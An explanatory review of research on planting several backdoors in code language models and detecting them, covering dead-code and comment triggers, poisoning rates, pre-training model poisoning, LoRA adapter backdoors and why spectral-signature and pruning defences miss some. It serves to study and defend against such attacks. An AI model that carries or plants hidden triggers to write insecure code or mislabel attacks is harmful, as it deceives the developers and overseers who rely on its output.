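# Planting many backdoors in code language models and detecting them

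## What a backdoor in a code model is

A code language model is a language model trained largely on source code to complete, write, summarise or classify programs. A backdoor in such a model is a learned link between a pattern in the input, called the trigger, and an output that someone chose in advance, called the target. Without the trigger, the model works as usual, so a backdoor is hard to notice in ordinary pre-release tests, which contain no triggers. An attacker might use a backdoor to make a coding assistant suggest insecure code, or to make a tool that summarises code changes describe a dangerous change as routine.

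Most published studies plant a single backdoor in each model. But a model trained on public code could pick up several, from one attacker or from several acting independently, and results for one backdoor may not apply to that case. The model might not learn all of them, the backdoors might interfere with one another, or a scanner might stop after finding one.

### How developers train and share code models

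Developers usually build a code model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict missing or following pieces of code from a large dataset. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a smaller dataset for a specific task. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a small example for the programming language Pharo. The pre-training set contained whole Pharo methods, which the models learned to predict from left to right. The fine-tuning set contained methods with parts of the body masked, which is closer to the gaps a programmer wants a completion tool to fill. Both sets came from public repositories.

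Code models are usually trained on public code. *Comparing the Pre-trained Models of Source Code by Re-pre-training* (2026) found that 8 of the 15 code models it examined used the same pre-training corpus, CodeSearchNet, which contains functions and their documentation scraped from open-source repositories. Anyone can publish a repository and try to get samples into such a corpus. Doing so to change what a model learns is called data poisoning.

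Most people who use a code model didn't train it themselves. They downloaded it, often from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. *Generate with CodeXHug* (2026) found 7,325 different Hugging Face models used in 372,063 Python files on GitHub.

Many users then fine-tune what they downloaded, and they can do this in two ways. Full fine-tuning changes every weight and leaves the user with a complete new copy of the model. The cheaper way is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced: the original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only some small matrices beside them. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), slightly simplified, a layer with weight matrix W and input x normally computes Wx. With an adapter it computes

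Wx + BAx,

where A squeezes the input down to a few numbers and B expands them back to full size. How many numbers lie in between is the adapter's rank. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million in all, a rank-16 adapter trains 131,072, under 1%. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training moves it. Afterwards the user can add BA into W for good, and the merged model has the same shape as the original.

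An adapter can also be distributed as a small separate file. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) puts the number on Hugging Face in the hundreds of thousands, each fitted to a particular base model, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that one common library needs only two extra commands to train one. These files are large enough to hold a backdoor. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for a general language model, not a code model, to classify prompts as attacks or harmless requests. An adapter whose training data included 25 poisoned examples scored 95.7% on ordinary test prompts, the same as the clean adapter, but labeled every attack containing the trigger as harmless.

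### Trigger and target

The definition that researchers still use comes from Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*; *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) credits them with it. They treat a backdoor as a pair of operations. The trigger operation t turns an input x into a slightly different input, t(x). The target operation r turns the correct output y into the output the attacker wants, r(y). If F is the trained model, the backdoor's success rate is the probability, over ordinary samples (x, y), that

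F(t(x)) = r(y).

To plant the pair, the attacker adds samples of the form (t(x), r(y)) to the training data. The poisoning rate is the share of the dataset made up of these samples. Terminology varies between papers. *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin et al., 2024) uses "trojan" as a synonym for "backdoor" and "payload" as a synonym for "target".

A trigger in code has to leave the program working, or a compiler or a test will expose it. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used dead code, meaning statements that never run. Their fixed trigger is the same piece of dead code in every poisoned sample. For their grammatical trigger, a small set of rules generates the dead code at random, so the wording varies between samples but the general shape stays the same. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) adds adaptive triggers,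 which depend on the surrounding code. A trigger can also be a renamed variable, a phrase in a comment, or something that already occurs in the input, in which case the attacker changes only the outputs.

Targets can also be static or dynamic. A static target is the same output every time, while a dynamic target is a modified version of the correct output. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi had models predict a method's name from its body. Their static target was one fixed name, and their dynamic target was the correct name with an extra word in front.

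The kind of target affected the success rate far more than the kind of trigger. With 1% of the training data poisoned, static targets succeeded on 93.6% to 99.9% of triggered inputs, across two model designs and both Java and Python, and grammatical triggers did almost as well as fixed ones. Dynamic targets at 10% poisoning reached between 59% and 70% on Java and under 18% on Python. A test that plants many static targets in one model therefore covers the easier case. Poisoning did little harm to the models' performance on clean code. The first Java model scored 36.4 on the standard accuracy measure before poisoning and between 36.5 and 38.0 after it.

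A backdoor can enter a code model during pre-training or fine-tuning. Nine of the ten papers that Hussain and colleagues reviewed describe backdoors planted during fine-tuning. The tenth describes one planted during pre-training so that it would persist whatever task users later fine-tuned the model for. The motive is not always hostile. One of the ten papers describes putting triggers into restricted repositories so that the owners could tell whether somebody had trained a model on their code.

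### Four arrangements with one name

Terms such as "multi-trigger" and "multi-target" cover several different situations. Suppose there are three harmless triggers (a red, a blue and a green tag) and three harmless targets (the words APPLE, PEAR and PLUM).

| Arrangement | Example | Trigger-target pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Many triggers for one target | red → APPLE, blue → APPLE, green → APPLE | 3 |
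| One target per trigger | red → APPLE, blue → PEAR, green → PLUM | 3 |
| Several attackers, one dataset | Ann contributes red → APPLE samples and Ben contributes blue → PEAR samples; one training run takes in both | 2 |
| One backdoor after another | A model learns red → APPLE from Ann; later it trains further on Ben's blue → PEAR samples | 2 |

The first two rows describe which behaviour each trigger causes, and the last two describe who plants the trigger-behaviour pairs and when, so a real model can fit one of the first two rows and one of the last two. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three triggers the same wrong label. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) used eight triggers, each with its own behaviour, such as answering in French or in capitals. Both papers studied general language models.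 The last two rows come from research on image classifiers. Li, He and colleagues (2024) call them parallel and sequential poisoning in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*.

If every tag leads to APPLE, a defender who discovers that APPLE is a planted output can disable all three backdoors by blocking it, but if each tag has its own target, finding APPLE does not help with PEAR. When Ben trains the model after Ann, his training may partly erase her backdoor, which cannot happen in the same way if the model is trained on both sets of samples together.

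The term "multi-trigger" also has different meanings in different papers. *Lethe* (2025) uses it for a backdoor that fires only when all of its triggers appear together. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) calls that a composite trigger and uses "multi-trigger" for triggers that each work alone. Counting pairs avoids most of this confusion. For example, a red tag and a blue tag that produce APPLE only in combination are one trigger with two parts, so they count as one pair.

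Poisoning rates also need care, because some papers report the total across all triggers and others report the rate per trigger. Li and colleagues report a total of 10% for ten triggers, so each trigger poisons 1% of the data. Sivapiromrat and colleagues report 3% per trigger, so their three triggers together poison about 9%.

### Measuring a backdoor

Papers on these backdoors often report three measurements. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without a trigger that still produce a target. Clean performance is how well the model performs its normal task on ordinary inputs. The score used depends on the task. For example, it can be accuracy for a classifier or, for a summariser, BLEU, which measures overlap with a human-written summary.

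Here are invented results for a model with two backdoors, red → APPLE and blue → PEAR:

| Inputs | Number | Model outputs APPLE | Model outputs PEAR | Normal output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With red tag | 200 | 180 | 6 | 14 |
| With blue tag | 200 | 30 | 120 | 50 |
| With no tag | 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 996 |

The red backdoor's attack success rate is 180/200, or 90%. The blue one's is 120/200, or 60%. The false trigger rate is (3 + 1)/1,000, or 0.4%. If a paper reported only the average success rate, 75%, readers would not see the gap between the two backdoors or the 30 blue-tagged inputs for which the model produced APPLE. Those 30 are cross-activations, in which one backdoor's trigger produces another's target. Interference is the drop in one backdoor's success rate caused by the presence of others, and measuring it requires a second model that contains only that backdoor. If blue → PEAR reached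 85% in a model of its own, its 60% here would mean 25 percentage points of interference.

A success rate also has to be compared with a baseline, because a model will sometimes produce an ordinary target label such as "negative" by mistake. Sivapiromrat and colleagues inserted a phrase that they had never trained as a trigger and still got the target label about 20% of the time, so a 20% success rate in their setting indicates no backdoor.

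### What a defender has to work with

Defences differ mainly in the access they need. A company that trains or fine-tunes its own model has the training data and can search it for poisoned samples. Someone who downloads a model has the weights but usually not the data. Lelle describes an adapter user who can inspect every number in the file and run any input through the model, but does not know what went into the adapter. A defender with the weights can try trigger inversion, a search for an input that makes the model produce a suspicious output. A customer of a hosted service can only send inputs and read the replies.

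The middle position is very common. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) checked the 50 best models on EvalPlus, a code-writing benchmark, and found open training data for only two, both versions of StarCoder2. Outsiders cannot use defences that need the training data on the other 48.

The standard defence of that type is the spectral signature, which Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted from image research. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, records the model's internal vector for each sample, and finds the directions in which these vectors vary most. Poisoned samples share a feature that clean ones lack, so their vectors tend to lie far out along one of these directions. The defender deletes the most extreme samples, 1.5 times the suspected number of poisoned ones, and trains again. One direction was enough for images, but the signal from dead code is spread over more directions,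 so Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi settled on ten.

With 5% of the data poisoned and a static target, this method caught at least 99.9% of the poisoned samples in their simpler model. At 1%, the results became sensitive to the choice of vectors. For one fixed trigger in Java, the method caught 99.6% of the poisoned samples using vectors from one part of the network and none using vectors from another. Le and colleagues later found that the usual settings were not the best in two thirds of the attacks they tried.

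### How little a single backdoor needs

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, provide the most useful baseline for one backdoor in one code model. They fine-tuned three models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, to summarize a Java function in one sentence. The backdoor's target output was always the same misleading sentence, which a clean model would almost never produce by chance. They compared a fixed trigger, a grammatical trigger and a trigger that another code model generated for each function. Most runs used 10,000 training samples from CodeSearchNet.

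In eight of the nine combinations of model and trigger, the attack success rate rose abruptly, from zero to above 80%, as the number of poisoned samples increased from three to nine. Fewer than one in a thousand clean inputs produced the target behavior. Below a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the fixed trigger worked best and the model-written trigger worked worst.

Wang and colleagues drew attention with a result on a larger dataset, the Java corpus. They noticed that half of its repositories contribute at least 20 functions, so a single hostile repository could plausibly supply 20 poisoned samples. They put 20 into training sets of increasing size, up to the full 454,451, and concluded that 20 were still enough to implant a backdoor. That conclusion is worth checking against the figures before repeating it.

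| Trigger | CodeT5, 300,000 samples | CodeT5, 454,451 samples | CodeT5+, 300,000 samples | CodeT5+, 454,451 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 82.9% | 2.2% | 61.1% | 2.9% |
| Grammatical | 51.8% | 14.1% | 10.3% | 0.2% |
| Model-written | under 2% | 0% | 49.4% | 0.02% |

On the full corpus, "enough" means that a trigger worked at best about one time in seven, and mostly far less often. PLBART never learned the backdoor from 20 samples in any of the sets from 100,000 to 300,000. The alarming results are those at 300,000, but they are erratic. The grammatical trigger on CodeT5 worked only 10% of the time with 250,000 samples and 51.8% with 300,000, so the table does not support a precise threshold.

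The poisoning rate alone is a poor guide to whether a backdoor will work. A rate of 0.01% had no effect in a set of 10,000, where it amounts to one sample. In a set of 200,000, the same rate amounts to 20 samples, and all three kinds of trigger worked on CodeT5 and CodeT5+. When there is more than one backdoor, a fixed total of poisoned samples has to be divided among them, and each may get too few to work.

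Other factors also affected how often backdoors worked. Triggers with rarer words tended to work better, though the correlation was weak to moderate, and clearly longer triggers worked better than short ones, which gives defenders some idea of where to look first. Training in larger batches, so that each weight update averages over more samples, cut average success at a 0.1% poisoning rate from above 80% to below 5%. However, PLBART's clean score also fell from about 18 to 2.7 at the largest batch size, so part of this apparent protection may come from models having learned less overall. More passes over the data strengthened a backdoor at first but then sometimes weakened it, apparently because the model memorised the few poisoned samples whole. Adding randomness to the model's choice of words nearly halved some success rates at the lowest poisoning level tested, but had almost no effect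 once 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

Wang and colleagues also tried the spectral signature method on two of their poisoned sets, one with 8 bad samples in 10,000 and one with 20 in 300,000. It caught none of the bad samples. The method's rule lets it delete only 12 samples from the first set and 30 from the second, so it misses any bad sample that ranks even slightly below the cutoff.

### One backdoor as a test of a defence

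If every model in a benchmark has only one backdoor, the score doesn't distinguish finding one backdoor from finding all of them. For example, a trigger inversion method that recovers the red tag from the model with red → APPLE and blue → PEAR has correctly identified the model as backdoored. But if the defender then trains away the red link and releases the model, the blue one may remain. A real defender also doesn't know how many backdoors to look for, so there is no obvious point at which to stop searching.

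Some detection methods also depend on the backdoor being unusual. Li and colleagues argue that most detectors for image models search for a "shortcut", an unusually easy route from ordinary inputs to one particular output. If a model contains shortcuts to every output, none of them stands out. The spectral signature method could have a related problem, because several unrelated triggers may leave traces in more directions than the defender examines.

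The bias may not always make the defence look better than it is. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to install only needs to find one backdoor, and ten backdoors give a detector ten chances to do so. A detector that often misses a lone backdoor might therefore do well on this task, but it could leave the other nine in place.

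## The first code models with several targets: PLBART and CodeT5

In *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed early on that one code model can hold several backdoors. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who studied image classifiers.) They planted the same seven trigger-target pairs in both PLBART and CodeT5, two of the models that Wang and colleagues later tested with one backdoor at a time. They planted the backdoors during pre-training, not fine-tuning, so the attack had to work without the attacker knowing how the model would be used.

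This attacker has far more control than someone who slips a few samples into a public repository. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a literature review, classes the method as model poisoning, in which the attacker trains the model and publishes it. Only four of the 16 backdoor attacks in the review's summary table involve model poisoning. Li and colleagues took the released weights of both models and trained them further on CodeSearchNet, which has 2.1 million functions with comments and 4.1 million without, in six programming languages. Half of the training samples carried a planted pair, whereas Wang and colleagues usually needed less than 0.1% for their single backdoor. The results below are therefore for a model whose maker wants the backdoors there, and we can't infer much from them about accidental exposure to several poisoned repositories.

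In this scenario, a user then downloads the model and fine-tunes it on clean data, so searching that data for poisoned samples would find nothing.

### Labels and edits

Li and colleagues used two kinds of target. For classification tasks, such as deciding whether a function contains a vulnerability, the target is a label. For generation tasks, it is an edit to the code the model would otherwise have written.

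There are three such edits. An insertion adds a fixed block of faulty code, a deletion leaves out a statement, and an operator change reverses an operator, so that a test for equality becomes a test for inequality. When the input is code, the position of the trigger determines which statement the model alters. An English description contains no statements, so the faulty block can appear anywhere in the generated code and the model is supposed to change every operator. Deletions and operator changes are therefore dynamic targets.

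Li and colleagues kept the usual pre-training task of restoring masked code, but whenever the input contained a trigger, they replaced the expected answer with the edited version.

Two of the seven pairs are for labels, three are for turning code into other code, and two are for turning text into code, which has no deletion target. The triggers are fixed pieces of dead code or, in English text, rare words. The pre-trained model contains all seven pairs, but the experiments on any one downstream task use only two or three of them.

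### Where the number 2^m comes from

A label backdoor is harder to plant in advance because the user hasn't chosen the labels yet. Li and colleagues got around this by attacking the step before the label.

A classifier built on one of these models first uses the model to turn the program into a vector, here 768 numbers taken from the end of the sequence. A small classification layer, which the user adds and trains, then turns that vector into a label. The attacker can't control this layer, but can train the model to produce the same vector v for every input that contains a given trigger. The layer then has to give all those inputs the same label.

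Several triggers need several vectors, and for these Li and colleagues used a scheme from Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, a study of general language models. Divide the d numbers in the vector into m equal blocks, and fill each block entirely with +1 or entirely with −1. There are two choices for each block, and the choices are independent, so the number of different vectors is

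2 × 2 × … × 2 (m times) = 2^m.

With d = 768 and m = 3, each block has 256 numbers, and the eight vectors run from (+, +, +) to (−, −, −).

Opposite signs are useful because, with two labels, a vector v and its opposite, −v, will often lead to different ones. Suppose the classification layer computes a score w·v + b, where w and b are learned in fine-tuning, and picks the first label if the score is positive. The opposite vector gets the score −w·v + b. The two scores have different signs whenever w·v is larger in absolute value than b. For tasks with more labels, Shen and colleagues assumed that the labels' regions are spread fairly evenly through the space of possible vectors. Evenly spread vectors should then reach many of them.

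2^m is the number of vectors that the scheme can define, not the number of backdoors a model can hold. With one number per block, m is 768 and 2^m has 232 digits. No model could learn that many triggers. Li and colleagues used two of the vectors, all −1 and all +1, which is the case m = 1. Both of their classification tasks had only two labels, so a third trigger would have had the same target as one of the first two.

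Shen and colleagues tested more triggers in BERT, a general language model, and measured the share of a task's labels that at least one trigger could make the model predict. The figures for eight triggers are averages over ten rounds of training.

| Task | Labels | Triggers | Share of labels reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 | 8 | 95% |
| Subjects | 4 | 8 | 90% |
| YouTube | 9 | 8 | 67.8% |
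| YouTube | 9 | 16 | 82% |

On the nine-label task, doubling the number of triggers raised the average number of labels reached from about 6.1 to about 7.4, so most of the additional triggers must have produced labels that other triggers already produced. The attacker also can't choose in advance which trigger will give which label, because that depends on the user's data and the random initialization of the classification layer. The attacker has to find out by trying the triggers on the finished classifier.

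Du, Li and colleagues (2023) also studied general language models in *UOR*. They made a similar criticism of hand-picked vectors, which may cluster in part of the space and miss some labels entirely. They therefore reported two averages, one over triggers and one over labels. The distinction matters when a model has many backdoors, because every trigger can work perfectly even if half the labels have no trigger that produces them.

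Li and colleagues acknowledge another limit of this kind of label backdoor. If the user has the model write its answer as text instead of adding a classification layer, nothing uses the planted vector and the backdoor stays inactive.

### What was left after fine-tuning

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean data for five tasks: detecting defects, detecting whether two programs do the same thing, translating between Java and C#, repairing buggy Java, and writing Java from a description. They count seven datasets, because translation runs in both directions and the repair task has a "small" and a "medium" set.

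The label backdoors remained almost fully effective. Across both models, both classification tasks and both labels, the triggers produced their target label on 98% to 100% of inputs. Chance can't explain these results, because a classifier unaffected by the triggers would average 50% over the two labels.

The edits succeeded less often. The next table shows how often the model made the intended change to the intended statement, whether or not the rest of its output was right.

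| Task | PLBART: insert | PLBART: delete | PLBART: operator | CodeT5: insert | CodeT5: delete | CodeT5: operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C# | 94.1% | 61.3% | 64.7% | 96.2% | 87.1% | 66.5% |
| C# to Java | 96.3% | 53.8% | 61.5% | 99.8% | 57.8% | 59.6% |
| Repair, small | 69.1% | 72.6% | 36.8% | 66.2% | 80.1% | 38.1% |
| Repair, medium | 92.7% | 73.4% | 62.6% | 64.3% | 86.5% | 66.6% |
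| Text to Java | 80.5% | – | 12.8% | 83.8% | – | 14.1% |

Operator changes did worst overall, especially in writing Java from text, where they succeeded about one time in seven or eight. That task requires the model to change every operator, not only one. It isn't clear how much of the weakness is due to fine-tuning, because the table has no matching figures from before it and the backdoor may never have been strong. Li and colleagues did track one case over time, insertion in PLBART on the small repair set. At ordinary learning rates, its success rate fell early in fine-tuning and then levelled off near 65%. At much higher rates, which make each training step change the weights more, it dropped sharply within about 1,000 steps.

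A stricter measure also requires the rest of the function to be correct. For insertions in Java-to-C# translation, about 55% of outputs passed in both models, not far below the roughly 65% that the models translate exactly right without a trigger. Deletions did much worse. CodeT5 removed the intended statement 87.1% of the time in the same task, but only 31.9% of outputs passed. On the medium repair set, no edit passed more than 6.2% of the time, but even the unpoisoned models repair only about 7% of those functions exactly.

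On clean inputs, the backdoored models scored about the same as unpoisoned ones. The largest drop was in PLBART's exact-match rate for writing Java from text, from 20.9% to 19.9%, and several scores rose. The comparison probably favors the backdoored models slightly, because the unpoisoned models seem to have been the released versions, while the backdoored ones had a long extra round of training, half of it on clean code. That extra training could have hidden a small loss from the poisoning.

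### Signs of interaction between the pairs

Li and colleagues tested whether label backdoors and edit backdoors interfere with each other. They trained one PLBART with only the label pairs and another with only the edit pairs, then compared both with the model trained on all seven pairs. The success rate for the intended statement or label never differed by more than three percentage points, and the differences went in both directions. This is decent evidence that the two groups can coexist. It is less informative about backdoors within a group, which are more likely to interfere with each other. The model has to distinguish three triggers that all cause code edits, whereas the label backdoors act on a vector that the edit backdoors don't need.

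Another experiment put all three code triggers into the same input, each beside a different statement, and most of the individual success rates rose. On the small repair set, PLBART's rate for operator changes went from 36.8% to 74.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that more triggers make an attack more likely to succeed. If so, the triggers may not be entirely separate, since the two additional ones were supposed to cause other edits. The inputs may also have differed, because only functions with enough statements have room for three triggers. On the medium repair set, however, the success rate for insertions fell from 92.7% to 66.3%.

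The most useful result for a defender is that neither of two methods applied before fine-tuning removed all the backdoors from PLBART. The first, fine-pruning, disables neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. Disabling half the neurons in one layer lowered most of the backdoors' success rates, by up to 30 points, but eliminated none of the backdoors. The second method reset the model's final layers to random values. The success rate of insertions fell to 0% on every dataset, and that of operator changes fell to 0% on all but one, where it was 4.5%. Deletions still succeeded between 47% and 73% of the time, and a defender who tested only the insertion trigger would have missed them. Resetting the layers also lowered the rate of exact matches in translation by about ten percentage points.

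Li and colleagues conjecture that insertions and operator changes depend on the final layers because the model has to produce something new for them, but not for a deletion. Some of the surviving "deletions" could also be ordinary mistakes, since a model that translates or repairs a function badly can drop a statement without any backdoor. Li and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

Wu and Sang (2024) later reported five triggers with five targets in code generators, which they backdoored through fine-tuning. Neither team measured cross-activation directly. For Li and colleagues' two label triggers, it was at most about 2%, because in a two-label task a trigger that misses its own target necessarily produces the other one. There is no such limit for the edits, where an insertion trigger might sometimes cause a deletion, or for an edit trigger in a classifier's input. Neither team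 varied the number of pairs to see when success begins to fall. Li and colleagues' main models always had seven pairs, and their comparison models with fewer pairs left out a whole group at once.

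## Eight triggers compared in CodeGen adapters

In a preprint posted in July 2026, three researchers planted backdoors in LoRA adapters for CodeGen-350M-mono, a small Salesforce model that writes Python, and measured interference and cross-activation. They split eight triggers into two groups and never combined the groups in one adapter.

Three of the triggers are comments that look like a developer's notes. The other five are structural, meaning they change the code itself: renaming a variable, renaming the function (method renaming), replacing a number with an equivalent sum (constant unfolding), adding an assertion that always passes, and adding a block that never runs. Each target is a line of insecure code that the model should write somewhere in its output.

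The researchers poisoned 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of a training set of 17,715 Python functions from CodeSearchNet. When an adapter had several triggers, they split the poisoned samples equally among them. At 5%, there were 885 poisoned samples, so each structural trigger got 177 and each comment trigger got 295, or fewer if the adapter also learned reworded versions of the comments. In adapters with a single trigger, all 885 samples used that trigger.

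The researchers report 61 trained models but list only 51 configurations: 21 in the comment group, 24 in the structural group and six others that are described the same way as six in the comment group. The list is probably incomplete, because 61 runs at 14 minutes each would take about 14 hours, which matches the total training time they report.

### Success rates and false triggers

These are the results for adapters that held all the triggers in a group. Success rates are averages over the triggers.

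| Poisoning rate | Comments: success | Comments: false triggers | Structural: success | Structural: false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82.8% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 90.7% | 2.0% | 31.0% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 7.5% | 47.0% | 27.5% |
| 20% | 90.8% | 16.5% | 71.2% | 28.0% |

The comment triggers were already close to their maximum at 1%, with at most 59 samples each. The structural triggers barely worked at 1% and were still improving at 20%. At 5%, the structural adapter also wrote a target on about one in six clean inputs, which would make it fairly easy to detect by monitoring its output.

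The comment adapters' false trigger rate was not far below the poisoning rate. This may be because CodeGen learns to write whole functions, so it could sometimes write a trigger comment unprompted and then follow it with the target.

Ordinary tests of code quality revealed none of this. The clean adapter reproduced the reference code exactly in 20.0% of cases, and the poisoned ones did so in 19.0% to 20.8%. The structural adapter at 5% scored 19.0% despite its false triggers. The tests were not very sensitive, though. Only 25% of the clean adapter's outputs were valid Python, perhaps because generation stopped after a fixed length. The poisoned adapters did better, at 26.5% to 38.5%.

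Earlier work on code models casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that structural triggers are inherently harder for a model to learn. When Wang and colleagues poisoned more than 0.5% of their data, all their triggers, including two kinds of dead code, worked over 95% of the time. False triggers were still rare at 1%. *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports an average attack success rate of 98.3% with 2% of the data poisoned, across detecting defects, detecting duplicated code and repairing bugs. The structural triggers in the CodeGen study come from that paper's attack framework, CodePoisoner, which the study wrongly credits to Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi.

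Those studies used other models and mostly easier targets, such as a label or one fixed sentence, while CodeGen had to write a specific line in the middle of ordinary code. But the comment triggers reached 91% on the same task, so its difficulty can't be the whole explanation either.

The comment triggers may have worked better than the structural ones partly because they were rarer. The words and symbols in the structural triggers were about three times as common in the training data as those in the comments. Wang and colleagues also found that rarer triggers worked better, within a single type of trigger. The CodeGen researchers take the threefold difference as evidence that frequency doesn't predict how well a trigger works, but their experiment can't separate the effect of being a comment from the effect of being rare.

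### Interference, or fewer samples?

At 5% poisoning, the comment triggers succeeded 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points less often in the shared adapter than in separate adapters. For the structural triggers, the drop was 11.5 to 31 points. The researchers conclude that one adapter can easily hold three comment backdoors, but that five structural ones compete for its limited capacity.

This comparison changes both the number of triggers in an adapter and the number of poisoned samples per trigger. A structural trigger had 885 poisoned samples when it was alone in an adapter and only 177 when it shared one. The single-trigger adapters at 1% poisoning also had 177 samples, so they are a fairer baseline for the shared adapters.

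| Structural trigger | Alone, 885 samples | With four others, 177 samples each | Alone, 177 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable renaming | 58.0% | 35.0% | 6.0% |
| Method renaming | 55.5% | 31.0% | 0.5% |
| Constant unfolding | 40.0% | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Dead-code assertion | 66.5% | 35.5% | 4.0% |
| Dead-code block | 40.5% | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 52.1% | 31.0% | 4.1% |

Although the triggers had appeared to interfere with each other, every structural trigger did better in a shared adapter than alone when the number of samples was equal. The pattern also holds at a higher poisoning rate. At 20%, the shared adapter had about 709 samples per trigger and averaged 71.2%, more than single triggers achieved with 885.

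Shared targets may explain some of this help. The five structural triggers have only three different targets, because two pairs of triggers each share one. The adapter was therefore trained on most targets more often than on any one trigger, which may have made it more likely to output those lines whatever the input. The high false trigger rate fits that explanation.

The original comparison is still relevant to an attacker with a fixed number of poisoned samples, because splitting 885 samples among five structural triggers gave weaker backdoors than using them all for one. But the comparison isn't evidence that the backdoors interfere with each other.

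The comparison at 5% is too easy a test to tell us much about the comments. Each comment already worked about 83% of the time with at most 59 samples, so cutting its samples from 885 to 295 was unlikely to weaken it much. The result does show that three comment backdoors with different targets can coexist at nearly full strength.

Sivapiromrat and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each trigger 150 poisoned samples, whether it was alone or with two others. In three general language models, the triggers' success rates stayed within two percentage points of their single-trigger values. Similar triggers reinforced one another. In one model, the first word of a two-word trigger worked 43% of the time if the model had learned only that trigger, and 71% if it had also learned others with similar internal representations. The structural triggers in CodeGen might also have reinforced one another,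 but Sivapiromrat and colleagues' triggers all had the same target, which probably makes reinforcement easier.

The CodeGen experiments used a single random seed, which matters most for the structural results. Lelle trained adapters with several seeds, which determined the choice of poisoned examples, the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data. The seed made a large difference when a backdoor worked only some of the time. In one general model with seven billion weights, five poisoned examples gave a success rate of 3% with one seed and 58% with another. The differences mostly disappeared once backdoors were reliable. At 5% poisoning in CodeGen, the comment triggers work reliably but the structural triggers do not, so another seed could easily change which structural trigger appears to lose most.

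Adapter size could matter too. Lelle found that cutting an adapter's rank from 16 to 8 lowered one backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 52.8% when training used 25 poisoned examples. The CodeGen experiments all used rank 16, so they don't show whether the five structural backdoors would have worked better with a larger adapter.

### The Trigger Specificity Index

The researchers measured cross-activation by showing an adapter each trigger in turn and checking its output for every target. Let M(i, j) be the share of inputs with trigger i for which the output contains the target of trigger j. The entries with i = j are correct activations, and the others are cross-activations. The Trigger Specificity Index, or TSI, is

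TSI = (average of M(i, i)) ÷ (average of M(i, j) over all pairs with i ≠ j).

In the earlier invented example, the red tag produced its target, APPLE, 90% of the time and the blue tag produced its target, PEAR, 60% of the time, an average of 75%. The red tag produced PEAR 3% of the time and the blue tag produced APPLE 15%, an average of 9%. The TSI is 75/9, or about 8.3. A value of 1 would mean the choice of trigger had no effect on which target appeared.

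At 5% poisoning, the comment adapter averaged 89.3% and 0.33%, a ratio of about 271. The researchers report 268, which is the ratio if the rounded 0.33% was 0.333%. The structural adapter averaged 29.2% and 23.4%, a ratio of 1.25.

The difference is real, but an index of 268 is more precise than the experiment can support. If the researchers used 200 inputs per trigger here, as they did for success rates, an average of 0.33% corresponds to four cross-activations in total. With one fewer, the index would have been about 357, with one more, about 214, and with none, infinite. The two averages are more informative than their ratio. A model can also have both a high index and a high false trigger rate, because the index ignores clean inputs.

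The structural result is harder to interpret because variable renaming has the same target as the dead-code assertion, and method renaming has the same target as the dead-code block. When a renamed variable makes the model write the target line, that line also counts as a cross-activation to the assertion. Four of the 20 cross-activation entries are affected. If those four are about as high as the average success rate, removing them lowers the average cross-activation to about 22% and raises the index to 1.33.

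The researchers argue that the bias goes the other way, so true confusion may be worse than they measured. Their argument is reasonable, because a model that mistook a renamed variable for an assertion would still write the correct line, and nobody would notice the mistake. The experiment would need five different targets to show which effect is larger. Either way, the structural index would have to be wrong by a factor of about 200 to match the comment index.

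### Does the model respond to unusual code?

From these results, the researchers infer two regimes of backdoor learning. In the first, which they call associative binding, the model learns to link each comment separately to its own target. In the second, distributional confusion, it learns only that unusual-looking code should lead to a target, without distinguishing between kinds of unusual code.

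Confusion in a shared adapter could result from training five triggers together, so it doesn't establish the second regime. The researchers therefore took the adapters that had learned only one structural trigger and tested them on the other four. They counted an output if it contained any of the three targets.

| Adapter's only trigger | Response to that trigger | Average response to the other four | Range |
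|---|---|---|---|
| Variable renaming | 58% | 46.0% | 42–50% |
| Method renaming | 5% | 3.0% | 0–7% |
| Constant unfolding | 45% | 46.5% | 45–49% |
| Dead-code assertion | 63% | 51.5% | 47–55% |
| Dead-code block | 46% | 43.3% | 35–55% |

Four of the five adapters responded almost as often to triggers they weren't trained on as to their own. Competition between triggers can't explain this.

It is harder to say what those adapters were responding to. The researchers compare the responses with an expected false trigger rate of 0.5% to 2%, but that range comes from the comment adapters. At the same poisoning level, the structural adapter with all five triggers had a false trigger rate of 17.5%, and the researchers don't report a rate for the single-trigger structural adapters. If a single-trigger adapter writes its target on 15% or 20% of clean inputs, that rate would explain much of its response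 to other triggers, without any reaction to unusual code.

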